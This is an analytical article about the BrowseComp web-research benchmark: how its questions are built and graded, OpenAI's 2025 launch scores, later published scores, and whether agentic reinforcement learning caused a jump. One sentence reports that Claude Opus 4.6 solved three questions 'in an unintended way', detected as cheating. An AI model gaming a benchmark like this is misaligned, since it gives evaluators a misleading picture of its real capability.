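# BrowseComp and the 2025 jump in web research by AI agents trained with reinforcement learning

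## What BrowseComp asks and how a web research agent answers

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions that tests how well AI systems find information on the web. OpenAI released it in April 2025. Each question has one short answer, such as a name or a title. The evidence for the answer is on public web pages, but an agent may have to search tens or even hundreds of sites to find it, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*. Older benchmarks such as SimpleQA asked for facts that a quick search could find, and models with a browsing tool could already answer nearly all of their questions.

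BrowseComp is meant for deep-research agents. These are language models (programs that learn to produce text from large amounts of existing text) that search, read and reason over many steps before they answer. At launch, OpenAI's deep-research agent answered about half of the questions correctly, while its ordinary chat model answered almost none. People often attribute this gap to a new kind of training, but whether they are right depends a good deal on what the questions are like.

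### Writing a question backwards

OpenAI had human trainers write every question, starting from the answer. According to Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof (2025) in *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents*, a trainer first picked an object, such as a person or a place, and then chose a set of properties that together fit only that object. The question asks for the object that has all of those properties. Trainers picked subjects they knew well, so the set covers entertainment, science, sports and history.

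Here is an invented example. The book, the people and the places do not exist. A trainer happens to know a novel, *The Tin Orchard*, and writes:

> Which 1960s novel is set in a town that now lies under a reservoir, was written by someone who once worked as a ship's radio operator, and became a film whose composer had played professional football?

Suppose that 200,000 novels came out in that decade. Suppose also that one in 500 has an author who was once a ship's radio operator, one in 200 takes place in a town that has since gone under water, and one in 1,000 became a film with music by a former footballer. (These figures are made up too.) If the clues are independent of one another, the number of novels that should fit all of them by chance is

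200,000 × 1/500 × 1/200 × 1/1,000 = 0.002.

So the trainer can be fairly sure that no other book fits all the clues, without having searched for one. Yet each clue alone leaves many candidates, with 400 novels for the radio operator, 1,000 for the drowned town and 200 for the footballer. Someone who already suspects *The Tin Orchard* can confirm it with a few lookups, but anyone else has to work through these candidates, and no web page has a list of them. This is what OpenAI means by questions that are "hard to find but easy to verify".

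Real BrowseComp questions often contain more clues than this one. To test agents on vague requests, *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) used a language model to split BrowseComp questions into separate clues, show two of the weakest and hide the rest. The 699 questions that passed the study's checks had between 2 and 20 hidden clues, or 4 to 22 in all, though these counts are rough because they depend on how the model split the questions.

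The trainers also had rules for difficulty. They ran five different Google searches and confirmed that the answer was not on the first page of results for any of them. They aimed for problems that would take most people more than ten minutes, and revised or rejected questions that turned out to be quick to answer. Allabadi and colleagues describe the ten-minute rule more strictly, as a check that another person could not answer within that time. Trainers also filtered the questions by trying them on OpenAI's existing models, which affects how to interpret the launch scores. Finally, the answer could not change over time.

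The method's weak point is its assumption that the clues are independent. Clues about one object tend to be related, and a writer who went to sea may well be more likely than most to write about drowned towns. A second answer that the trainer never thought of can then fit all the clues. OpenAI began with 1,287 questions and dropped 21 whose reference answers were ambiguous or incorrect, according to *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark*, a summary by Weights & Biases, a company that makes software for AI developers. The summary also reports that OpenAI's deep-research agent failed some of the remaining questions in all of 64 attempts, but could find supporting evidence for most of these once it was told the answer. The answers to those questions were on the web, but the agent could not find them from the questions alone.

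### Grading, and how people did

A second language model marks the agent's final answer right or wrong by comparing it with the trainer's reference answer. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which reuses the original prompts in a version of the test with a fixed collection of documents, notes that the prompt also requires the agent to state its confidence as a percentage. This percentage does not affect the score but is used to measure calibration, which is how closely an agent's confidence matches how often it is right.

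A model grades the answers because a program that compares strings letter by letter would reject "7 March" where the reference has "March 7". Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company that makes the Claude models, lists this brittleness as the main weakness of string matching. A model grader's verdicts can vary from run to run, however, and somebody has to check them against those of human graders. Such grading is less likely to go wrong with answers of a few words than with essays.

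OpenAI also had experienced trainers try 1,255 of the questions. Within two hours, they arrived at an answer for 29.2% of them (about 366), and 86.4% of those answers (about 317) matched the reference. People therefore matched the answer key on about 25% of the questions they attempted. That figure is more comparable to a model's score than 29.2% is, because models get credit only for matches.

Each of the 50 or so mismatches is either a human error or a sign that another answer also fits the clues. If some questions have a second valid answer, even a perfect searcher would score somewhat below 100%.

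*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a newer benchmark about recent events, used ten BrowseComp questions to screen each professional annotator it recruited. The annotators worked alone, using only web search, and had to spend at least two hours before they could give up. Two correct answers were enough to pass.

### From one search to many

If the whole question about the drowned town is pasted into a search engine, the results will be about reservoirs, marine radio and footballers. No single page contains all of the clues. The novel's title and plot are on a page about the novel, the author's years at sea are in an obituary, the flooding of the town is in a local history, and the composer's time as a footballer is in a club's records. None of these pages is a good match for the whole question.

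Chen and colleagues used entire BrowseComp questions as search queries and counted how many of the documents needed for the answer appeared in the top five results. Keyword search found 1.2% of them, and the best search method they tried found 14.5%. But when they gave the documents to GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model that does no long reasoning, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. They used only questions for which people had managed to assemble the evidence, which probably raised this score a little. Even so, finding the right documents is clearly the hard part, and working out the answer from them is fairly easy.

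An agent therefore has to break the question into parts. For the invented question, it might start with the composer, who is the rarest clue, and search for film composers who had played professional football. After reading enough pages, it has four names. It looks up their film credits and finds nine films that adapt novels of the 1960s. It then reads about the setting of each novel and finds two set in valleys that engineers later dammed. One of the two novelists was a schoolteacher all her life, but an obituary of the other mentions six years as a radio officer on cargo ships. The agent confirms the remaining details, that the town went under water and that the first edition is from 1967, and answers *The Tin Orchard*.

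The first search could also miss the composer, for example if his biography mentions only "a youth spent at the club". All four names it returns would then be wrong, and so would every film found from them. The agent would have to notice that these names don't lead to the answer, drop them, and start again from another clue, perhaps from lists of flooded towns. It would also have to keep track of what it has ruled out and avoid answering with a novel that fits only two of the three clues. These decisions account for most of BrowseComp's difficulty for an agent, and a single question may require dozens of them.

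Allabadi and colleagues compared the two ways of working. They took an open-source system that writes one general query, opens the top result and answers from that page. On 60 BrowseComp questions it got none right. They then rebuilt it so that it would

- extract the constraints from the question and turn them into sub-questions,
- search for each sub-question and pull the relevant facts out of the pages,
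- judge what the evidence so far established, and add new sub-questions where something was missing,
- stop when it had an answer it was confident in, or ran out of time.

The rebuilt system answered six of the 60 questions correctly (10%), too few to put much weight on the exact figure. Two commercial systems, one from Anthropic and one from Google, also scored zero on the same 60. The rebuild changed only prompts and software, with no training of the model. The experiment suggests that a loop of searching and checking is necessary for these questions, but that having the loop doesn't make a system good at using it. People use the same loop and do two or three times better.

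### Training terms and scoring terms

Most of the vocabulary for how a model gets good at the loop comes from the order in which developers build the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes that order.

Developers first pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no further training for any particular behaviour. Base-model scale refers to the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and the amount of data and computation used in pretraining.

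Everything after that is post-training, and two kinds matter here. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train the model to imitate recorded examples. For a search agent, each example is a trajectory, the full record of a search session, including its thoughts, tool calls, results and final answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model makes its own attempts and the training procedure rewards the good ones, which makes the model more likely to produce similar attempts. This is simplest where a program can check the outcome, as with a sum or a short factual answer. Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) applies the same idea to a model that uses tools over many steps. The model decides when to stop searching and reading, and the reward depends on the outcome of the attempt.

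A reasoning model is one that developers have trained by reinforcement learning (RL) to write a long chain of thought before it answers. It may have no tools, so it can have had plenty of RL without ever practising a web search. This is easy to overlook when people credit "RL" with a result.

The harness is the software around the model, including its tools, prompts, step limits, and method for handling material that no longer fits in the model's context window. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. If two companies use different harnesses, the difference between their scores can also come from the harnesses, not just the models.

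Then there is the matter of how many tries an agent gets. The usual score is pass@1, the share of questions that an agent answers correctly in one attempt. The more generous pass@k is the share that it answers correctly in at least one of k attempts. If an agent has a chance p of solving a given question, and its attempts are independent, then its chance of solving the question at least once in k attempts is

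1 − (1 − p)^k.

Agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@4 scores. If an agent with a pass@1 of 50% has an even chance on every question, its pass@4 is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. If it always solves half of the questions and never solves the other half, its pass@4 is still 50%. BrowseComp results mix these two patterns, since OpenAI's agent solved some questions every time and others never. A pass@4 from one source is therefore a poor guide to a pass@1 from another, and the two shouldn't be listed in the same column.

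### What a good score leaves out

OpenAI compared BrowseComp to programming competitions, which it called "an incomplete but useful benchmark for coding agents". The most obvious gap in BrowseComp is that it doesn't test long reports. People who use a deep-research product mostly want several pages on a broad question, but BrowseComp answers are at most a few words long.

BrowseComp's questions also include every clue the agent needs, whereas real users tend to leave things out. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests how agents handle missing details. Each of its 210 questions describes an obscure target only by features that it shares with something better known, and the agent can get the rest by putting yes-or-no questions to a simulated user. The best of 17 models, GPT-5, answered 13.73% correctly. When the researchers supplied the missing details up front, the best score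 was 71.50%. The models mostly did not ask questions, even though they could. When the researchers forced one model to ask before answering, its accuracy rose from 14% to 40%. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well ask more. But the gap was present in models that were improving fast on BrowseComp, so that progress had not carried over to *InteractComp*.

BrowseComp also doesn't measure how well an agent judges its sources. Anthropic recommends that tests of research agents check whether the sources support the agent's claims, whether the agent has covered the key facts, and whether the sources are authoritative or merely the first it found. BrowseComp's grader checks only the final answer, so an agent that guessed the right name, or found it on a carelessly written fan page, gets the same mark as one that traced every clue to a reliable document.

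### The claim, in two parts

In OpenAI's 2025 launch figures, GPT-4o, its standard chat model, scored near zero on BrowseComp, while its deep-research agent scored 51.5%. People often take this as evidence that reinforcement learning on search tasks caused a sudden jump in what AI systems could do on the web, and that larger base models contributed little. Some recent history makes this plausible. Bengio and colleagues write that for a decade progress came largely from larger training runs, and that more of the recent gains have come from training models to reason in explicit steps and letting them work for longer. They add that larger pretraining runs still help.

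The popular interpretation conflates a claim about how progress went over time with a claim about what caused it, and evidence for one does not support the other.

1. **There was a discontinuity.** Scores on BrowseComp rose in 2025 by much more than the earlier trend would have led one to expect. A large gap between two systems does not establish this. There has to be an earlier trend to compare it with, and the systems have to be similar enough for the comparison to mean something.

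2. **Agentic RL caused it, rather than base-model scale.** Had OpenAI kept the same base model and left out the reinforcement learning on search tasks, most of the gain would have vanished. Had it kept the reinforcement learning and used a smaller or older base model, most of the gain would have remained. To support this, one has to separate agentic RL from supervised fine-tuning, from a better harness, from more computation spent on each question, and from answers that the model already knew.

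## The launch scores of 2025 and what they compare

OpenAI published BrowseComp with scores for five set-ups of its own models. Other research groups have since copied most of these scores into their papers, so readers can check them against one another. *WebSailor* (Li, Zhang and Yin, 2025), a paper about a search agent from Alibaba, repeats both GPT-4o scores and the deep research score. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025), about an agent from Tsinghua University and the company Z.AI, also gives the score for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *Beyond Turn Limits* (Tang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) includes the deep research score, and Weights & Biases gives the score for GPT-4.5, a larger chat model than GPT-4o.

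| System | Web browser | Score | Questions, out of 1,266 | Restated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.6% | about 8 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-4o with browsing | yes | 1.9% | about 24 | Li and colleagues; Lu and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5 | no | near zero | – | Weights & Biases |
| o1 | no | 9.9% | about 125 | Lu and colleagues; Weights & Biases ("nearly 10 percent") |
| Deep research | yes | 51.5% | about 652 | Li and colleagues; Tang and colleagues; Weights & Biases |

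Reports that repeat the launch scores disagree in a few places. Lu and colleagues give plain GPT-4o 0.9%, which is about four more correct answers. InfoQ lists GPT-4.5 among the models without a browser, but Weights & Biases reports near-zero scores for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 "even with browsing capabilities", which might suggest that GPT-4.5 had one.

The important disagreement is over which model deep research is built on. Allabadi and colleagues list GPT-4o, but OpenAI's own documents name a different model. If GPT-4o were the model, the launch scores would come close to a controlled experiment, with one base model scoring 1.9% before search training and 51.5% after it.

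### An early o3, trained to browse

OpenAI added deep research to ChatGPT in February 2025, about two months before it released BrowseComp. According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent runs on a version of o3 optimised for web browsing and data analysis. OpenAI had not yet released o3, a later reasoning model than o1. The *Deep Research System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the product, specifies that the agent used an early version of o3.

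OpenAI trained the agent with the same reinforcement learning methods as o1, but on tasks that required a browser and a tool for running Python code. It describes this as end-to-end reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks. "End to end" means that a single model makes every decision in an attempt, from the first query to the final answer, and training adjusts that model based on the result.

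According to the system card, OpenAI built new browsing datasets to train the agent. Some tasks had a single correct answer, while others were open-ended and came with a rubric listing what a good response should contain. A reasoning model graded each attempt against the answer or the rubric. OpenAI says the agent learned from this training to search, click, scroll and read files, and to work through many websites to find a specific piece of information or write a long report.

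OpenAI credits the training for the agent's ability to plan a search, backtrack and react to what it finds. That may well be correct, but the launch scores include no result for the same early o3 without the browsing training, so they do not measure how much the training added.

### The makers' case for end-to-end training

Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product at OpenAI, explained their approach three weeks after the launch in *OpenAI's Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, a podcast episode from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital. They argue against the common way of building agents, in which a developer writes out a graph of operations and puts a language model at some of the nodes. The model makes local decisions, but the developer has fixed the overall sequence of steps.

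Tobin had built agents like this at a start-up. He found that they quickly gave him a working prototype but failed in real use, because nobody can anticipate every situation an agent will meet. For the invented question about *The Tin Orchard*, a developer might write a program that searches for the composer, lists his films and then checks the setting of each novel. If the composer's biography doesn't mention football, the program gets stuck unless the developer wrote a branch for that case. Fulford argues that research consists largely of such surprises, and that a model can learn to change its strategy when they occur more flexibly than anyone could write down.

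Tobin also says that a general language model is often bad at the decisions at the nodes, because it was trained on things that resemble these decisions but not on the decisions themselves. He sums up the lesson as "you get what you optimize for". If developers can train a model by rewarding the outcome users want, he expects much better results than from connecting models that nobody trained for the task.

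They do allow exceptions. Fulford thinks a hand-built graph makes sense for a predictable workflow, and Tobin would put hard rules, such as a ban on accessing a certain database, in ordinary code.

This is a good argument that search training should help, but it is weak evidence of how much it did. It comes from the people responsible for the product, is based on their experience with other agents running on other models, and predates BrowseComp.

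When an interviewer asked how much of the agent's success came from web access and how much from the chain of thought, Fulford said it was "definitely a combination", and she attributed much of the agent's analytical ability to o3, the underlying model. Tobin said the quality of the training data was probably the biggest factor in the quality of a model. To explain why reinforcement learning had begun to work so well, he used an old analogy of Yann LeCun's, in which learning from raw data is the cake, supervised learning the frosting and reinforcement learning the cherries on top. Tobin said researchers in the mid-2010s were trying to add the cherries before they had the cake. On this account, reinforcement learning produces large gains because pretraining has already produced a capable model, which is at odds with the popular claim that base models contributed little.

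### Five changes at once

It is tempting to subtract 1.9% from 51.5% and call the difference the effect of agentic RL. But at least five things change between GPT-4o with browsing and deep research:

- Reasoning training. GPT-4o is an ordinary chat model. Deep research starts from o3, a reasoning model.
- Search training. Deep research had practised on hard browsing tasks.
- Tools. Deep research could run Python code as well as browse, and nothing in the published accounts establishes that the two systems had the same browser.
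- Length of attempt. Deep research takes 5 to 30 minutes over a query in ChatGPT. Allabadi and colleagues report that its BrowseComp score ranged from about 10%, with little answering-time compute, to 51.5% with a great deal.
- Base model. In its April post launching o3, OpenAI (2025) names no base model, so the pretraining may differ too.

Comparing deep research with o1 instead removes only part of the problem. Both are reasoning models, but they had different amounts of reasoning training. OpenAI reports that it put another order of magnitude of training compute into reinforcement learning for o3. (That figure is for the finished o3, and the early version inside deep research may have had less.)

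OpenAI's tests also give direct evidence that the model inside deep research was stronger than o1 at tasks other than browsing. With browsing switched off, it scored nearly three times as high as o1 on college-level hacking challenges, though OpenAI cautions that o1's score came from a slightly older set of challenges and may be too low. Still, a model that is so much better at one kind of multi-step problem might be better at BrowseComp for the same reasons, regardless of what its search training added.

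To separate these causes, one would want each model's score with and without the same browser. Half of those scores are missing:

| Model | Without a browser | With a browser |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4.5 | near zero | missing |
| o1 | 9.9% | missing |
| Early o3 without the browsing training | missing | missing |
| Deep research | missing | 51.5% |

The most important missing score is for early o3 with a browser but without the browsing training. If it had scored 45% with the same tools and time, the training would account for only 6.5 points, whereas a score of 5% would mean the training accounted for nearly the whole result. The launch scores are compatible with both possibilities. Testing GPT-4.5 with the same browser would help with the other half of the claim, by showing whether a larger base model makes better use of the web.

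Li and colleagues provide two pairs of scores that give a rough idea of how high o1 might have scored with a browser. o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, scored 6.1% without tools and 26.3% with a browser. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went from 2.0% to 9.5%. o1 would have reached 43% to 47% if a browser had multiplied its score by as much as it multiplied theirs, but only 17% to 30% if it had added the same number of points.

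There is reason to doubt all of these numbers, because both models used a different harness from OpenAI's, and OpenAI had trained o4-mini to use tools by reinforcement learning, which is one of the things in question. But the estimates differ by 30 points, which is most of the gap between o1 and deep research.

Tang and colleagues report that the finished o3 later scored 49.7% with tools. This score doesn't fill the gap either, because OpenAI had by then trained o3 to use tools as well.

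### What the GPT-4o and o1 scores do show

The two GPT-4o scores are the closest thing to a controlled comparison at launch. Both are listed under the same model name, and the main difference is the browser. Adding it raised the score by 1.3 points, or about 16 questions. Web access had been enough for SimpleQA, but not for BrowseComp, which requires long searches that GPT-4o could not carry out.

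This rules out the simplest alternative to the popular claim, namely that deep research did well only because it had a browser and the other models did not. But a model that can plan a search and notice its own mistakes may gain far more than 1.3 points from a browser, as o4-mini did. If so, we can't subtract a single "effect of the browser", because the effect depends on the model.

The o1 score is odder, because o1 answered about 125 questions correctly without looking at any web pages, five times as many as GPT-4o did with a browser. It must have recalled facts from its training data and reasoned about which ones fitted the clues. For the invented question, a model might remember a footballer who composed film music, then a film he worked on, and then the novel it was based on.

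Agentic RL may not explain the whole rise from GPT-4o to deep research. Some of it probably came from better reasoning, which needs no practice at searching. And since a model could answer about a tenth of the questions from memory, deep research may have recalled some of its 652 correct answers too, using the web only to confirm them. Its score without browsing would measure this. OpenAI did run deep research with and without browsing on other tests. On questions about mistakes in laboratory protocols, for example, the released version scored 28% with browsing and 27% without, so browsing made almost no difference. It presumably makes much more difference on BrowseComp, but the launch scores do not show how much.

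### Questions that the models had already failed

Another problem with the low scores is that the trainers kept only questions that OpenAI's existing models had failed. According to InfoQ, those models were GPT-4o with and without browsing, o1, and an early version of deep research. OpenAI then reported scores on the remaining questions for the same models, but with a later version of deep research.

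The models used to filter the questions still score above zero, because a language model can fail a question on one attempt and solve it on the next. But the filter can lower their scores a great deal.

Take a pool of 1,000 questions and a model that solves half of them with probability 0.8 and never solves the rest. Its score on the whole pool is 40%. Now let it try each question once, and keep only the questions it fails. These are the 500 that it never solves and about 100 of the others. On a second attempt at these 600, it solves about 80, and its score is

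80 / 600 ≈ 13%.

The model is as good as before. A second model that is equally good overall, but whose successes are independent of the first model's, would still score 40% on the same 600 questions. Anyone who saw only the two scores would think the second model was three times as capable.

More generally, let p be a model's chance of solving a given question, with mean μ and variance σ² over the pool. If the filter keeps the questions that the model fails once, its expected score on them is

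E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p] = μ − σ²/(1 − μ).

In the example, μ is 0.4 and σ² is 0.16, so the score falls by 0.16/0.6, or about 27 points. If the model had the same chance of solving every question, σ² would be zero and the filter would not change the score. The score falls most for a model that reliably solves some questions and never solves others.

The effect also grows quickly with the number of attempts. When Lu and colleagues made training questions for their own agent, they gave a frontier model such as GPT-4o four attempts at each question, with basic search, and discarded any question it solved even once. In the example above, a filter like that would leave fewer than one of the 500 solvable questions, and the model's score would fall from 40% to about 0.1%. Near-zero scores are therefore partly a result of how OpenAI chose the questions. This matters especially for the claim of a discontinuity,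 because people measure the jump from the older models' scores.

The trainers also filtered out questions that an early version of deep research could answer. If the released version failed on much the same questions as the early one, the filter lowered its score too, and the comparison is fairer than it first looks.

In the same toy model, if o1 solves some questions with probability 0.8 and never solves the others, and it had one attempt at each question, its 9.9% on the filtered questions would correspond to about 33% on the original pool. If the same holds for deep research, its 51.5% would correspond to about 72%. The filter would then hardly change the gap between them, which would be 39 points instead of the published 42. But if the released version of deep research was so different from the early one that the filter did not affect it, the comparison would be 33% against 51.5%, and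 the gap would shrink by more than half.

The first case is probably closer to the truth. Questions that are easy for o1 tend to be easy for deep research, so filtering against o1 also removes some questions that deep research would probably have answered. The filter can't plausibly explain the gap with GPT-4o, because the same correction raises GPT-4o with browsing only to about 9%. GPT-4.5 scored near zero even though it is not on InfoQ's list of filtering models, but it may well fail many of the questions that GPT-4o fails.

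### Practice on tasks of this kind

Weights & Biases notes that OpenAI trained deep research specifically for tasks like those in BrowseComp. The system card is consistent with this. It describes browsing tasks with one checkable answer and a model that learned to find specific information across many websites, which fits BrowseComp's questions. None of these accounts suggests that OpenAI trained the agent on the BrowseComp questions themselves.

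This similarity doesn't weaken the causal claim, since testing the effect of search training requires a system that has practised searching. If anything, it makes the claim more plausible, because practice usually helps most on similar tasks.

OpenAI wrote the training tasks, trained the agent and designed the benchmark, and its idea of a hard search probably influenced all three. The 51.5% score therefore shows only what an agent can do on the type of question it practised on. The other models at launch had no such practice, as far as OpenAI's accounts show, so the gap is larger than it would have been against an agent that another company had trained to search. On GAIA, a broader test of AI assistants where the previous best system also used tools, OpenAI reported a lead of less than four points.

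## Published scores since the launch and the test for a discontinuity

Developers have published BrowseComp scores for dozens of systems since April 2025, and the top scores have risen from about 50% to more than 90%. These scores show progress after deep research. Judging whether deep research was itself a sudden break requires evidence of earlier progress, which comes mostly from other benchmarks.

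### The series since April 2025

Nearly every score comes from a developer that tested its own model in its own harness. Steel.dev, which makes browser software for AI agents, runs a leaderboard called *BrowseComp* that lists 82 results up to 28 May 2026 and links each one to its source. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* compares three of the company's models, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, adds its newest models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 and its card for Claude Opus 5 describe the company's harness in more detail than most developers provide.

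| Release | System | Score | Set-up | Score from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | 49.7% | Python and browsing, high reasoning effort | Steel.dev |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 54.9% | search and browsing, thinking mode on | Steel.dev |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 65.8% | thinking mode on | OpenAI |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 77.9% | not stated | Steel.dev |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 77.3% | not stated | OpenAI |
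| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 83.7% | one agent; search, page fetching and code; summarises old material; up to 10 million tokens; thinking off | Anthropic |
| by May 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 82.7% | highest reasoning effort | OpenAI |
| by May 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 89.3% | not stated | Steel.dev |
| by May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 90.1% | highest reasoning effort | Steel.dev |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | one agent; search, page fetching and code; summarises old material; maximum effort | Steel.dev |
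| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | best result at any effort | OpenAI |
| mid-2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | best result at any effort | OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.8% | search, page fetching and code; summarises old material; up to 10 million tokens | OpenAI; set-up from Anthropic |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | best result at any effort | OpenAI |

(Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. "By May 2026" means that the model was on Steel.dev's list on 28 May.)

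The test set-ups differ enough that a gap of a few points between two companies' scores means little. In an extreme case, GPT-5.4 scored 82.7% in OpenAI's own test but only 40% to 53% in a harness from the search company Parallel, which allowed at most 25 searches and page visits. The score in that harness depended on which search service the model used.

Leaderboards also disagree about some of these values, usually because of a correction, a different configuration or a copying error. Anthropic first published 83.97% for Claude Opus 4.6, then lowered it to 83.73% in March 2026 after a better check for cheating found three more questions that the model had solved in an unintended way. A team of Opus 4.6 agents scored 86.6%. Opus 4.8, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model dates to 28 May, scored 84.3% with one agent and 88.5% with several. A list that uses one company's multi-agent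 score and another's single-agent score will rank their models wrongly. OpenAI's table lists Opus 5 at 90.8%, but a team of ten agents running a pre-release configuration of it reached 93.6% in Anthropic's test.

Copying errors are harder to spot. *OffSeeker* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a paper about training a search agent without live web access, gives DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 40.1%. Steel.dev lists that score for an experimental version, V3.2-Exp, and gives the final model 51.4%. Steel.dev also gives o4-mini 51.5%, exactly the score of deep research, while Li and colleagues report 26.3% for o4-mini with a browser. Different harnesses could explain some of that difference, but the exact match with deep research makes a mistake by Steel.dev more likely.

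ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, is usually reported to score 68.9%, but Steel.dev's list has no entry for it, so the figure has less support than those in the table. If that figure is right, OpenAI's scores went from 51.5% to 49.7%, 68.9% and 54.9% within about four months. The scores of products with their own tools and time limits do not follow one smooth curve.

OpenAI's standard models do form a fairly regular series after that. GPT-5 scored 54.9%, GPT-5.2 65.8%, GPT-5.3-Codex 77.3%, GPT-5.4 82.7% and GPT-5.5 84.4%. No step is larger than 12 points, whereas at launch deep research scored almost 50 points higher than GPT-4o with browsing. Newer models don't always score higher, though. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 79.3%, more than four points below Opus 4.6.

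### How far behind the open-weight models were

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download. Their scores matter here because they show how long it took other developers to match deep research, and because many of those developers published their training methods. Steel.dev lists these scores, among others:

| Release | Model | Score | Set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | WebSailor-72B | 12.0% | web agent |
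| July 2025 | GLM-4.5 | 26.4% | standard |
| August 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30.0% | search agent, thinking mode on |
| September 2025 | Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4% | research agent |
| September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | 45.1% | standard |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | 60.2% | with tools |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.4% | search agent, one attempt |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | 74.9% | one agent with context management |
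| by May 2026 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 83.4% | one attempt, maximum thinking |
| by May 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 86.3% | team of agents |

Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the first model in this series to pass 50%. It came out nine months after OpenAI launched deep research in ChatGPT and seven months after OpenAI published the agent's BrowseComp score. DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored almost exactly the same as deep research, followed a month later. The lag at about 50% was seven to ten months, depending on the model and starting date used.

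At about 85%, the lag was much shorter, at less than four months for both teams of agents and single agents. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 86.6% with a team of agents in early February 2026, and Kimi K2.6 had reached 86.3% with a team by 28 May. The closest single-agent scores were 83.7% for Opus 4.6 and 83.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with the same dates. However, no single open-weight agent on Steel.dev's list had passed 85% by 28 May, while Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 85.9%.

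The shorter lag may overstate how quickly open models were catching up in general, because some of the gains came from the harness. GLM-4.7 scored 52.0% in its standard set-up and 67.5% with context management, in which the harness summarised or discarded older material during the search. A good harness method can spread much faster than a trained model, because a developer that adopts it gets much of the gain without any new training.

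But the lag at 50% limits what one can claim about deep research. By the end of 2025, several other developers had roughly matched whatever advantage OpenAI had in February.

### What would count as a discontinuity

A discontinuity is a rise well above what the earlier trend predicted. Testing for one involves extending the trend in the best earlier scores to the new system's release date and comparing the prediction with the actual score. The excess is easiest to interpret as months of progress at the old pace. An excess of a year or more would be a clear discontinuity, but one month would not, because developers release their best models several months apart, so even steady progress comes in steps.

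Percentages are awkward for this, because a score can't go below 0% or above 100%. A common solution is to measure progress in log-odds,

L = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the share of questions that the system answers correctly. On this scale, a rise from 2% to 10% counts the same as a rise from 50% to about 84%. If L rises by r a month before the new system, then

excess in months = (actual L − predicted L) / r.

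The test for a discontinuity first requires an earlier trend to compare the deep research agent's score with. BrowseComp has none, because it was released two months after the agent.

One can try to reconstruct a trend by testing older models on the new benchmark. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and scored 1.9% with browsing. o1 came out in full in December 2024 and scored 9.9%, but without a browser. What it would have scored with one is unknown, and the rough estimates from other models' gains run from 17% to 47%. Drawing a line from GPT-4o through each possible o1 score gives very different predictions for February 2025:

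| Assumed score for o1 with a browser | Predicted best score, February 2025 | Deep research, at 51.5%, is |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% (the browser adds nothing) | 15% | 7 months ahead |
| 17% | 29% | 3 months ahead |
| 47% | 73% | 2 months behind |

The reconstruction therefore can't show whether there was a discontinuity. A line through two points doesn't show how much scores normally vary around the trend, and the trainers' filtering of the questions lowered both of the older scores. Even on the assumption most favourable to a discontinuity, deep research was about seven months ahead, which is a large lead for a single release but much smaller than "from zero to half" suggests.

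### The models in between

Many later models scored between GPT-4o and deep research. Zhou and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.2%, Kimi K2 at 14.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 at 30.0%, mostly from other groups' reports. Together with Tongyi DeepResearch at 43.4% and o3 at 49.7%, these scores are spread fairly evenly between near zero and 50%.

This counts against one version of the discontinuity claim, in which a model either can search persistently or can't, and scores jump from about zero to about 50% once it can. If that were true, scores such as 12% and 30% would be rare. BrowseComp evidently measures an ability that models can have to different degrees. The gap between low and high scores in OpenAI's launch table arose partly because OpenAI tested only five set-ups.

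The intermediate scores don't show that progress over time was smooth, because all of these models came out after deep research, and later models could fill in the range even if the top score had jumped. Evidence of gradual progress would be systems from before February 2025 that scored 20% or 30%. The best candidate among the models with published scores is DeepSeek-R1, from January 2025. It scored only 9.5% with a browser in the test that Li and colleagues report, which is some evidence for a jump, though R1 was using a harness that OpenAI had no part in.

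Claude Sonnet 4 is also some evidence for the other side of the argument. It was a large, capable model released three months after deep research, but it scored only 12.2%. A strong 2025 model evidently could not reach 50% in just any harness with a web search tool. That makes it more plausible that deep research had something specific that Sonnet 4 lacked, such as search training or a better harness.

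### GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam

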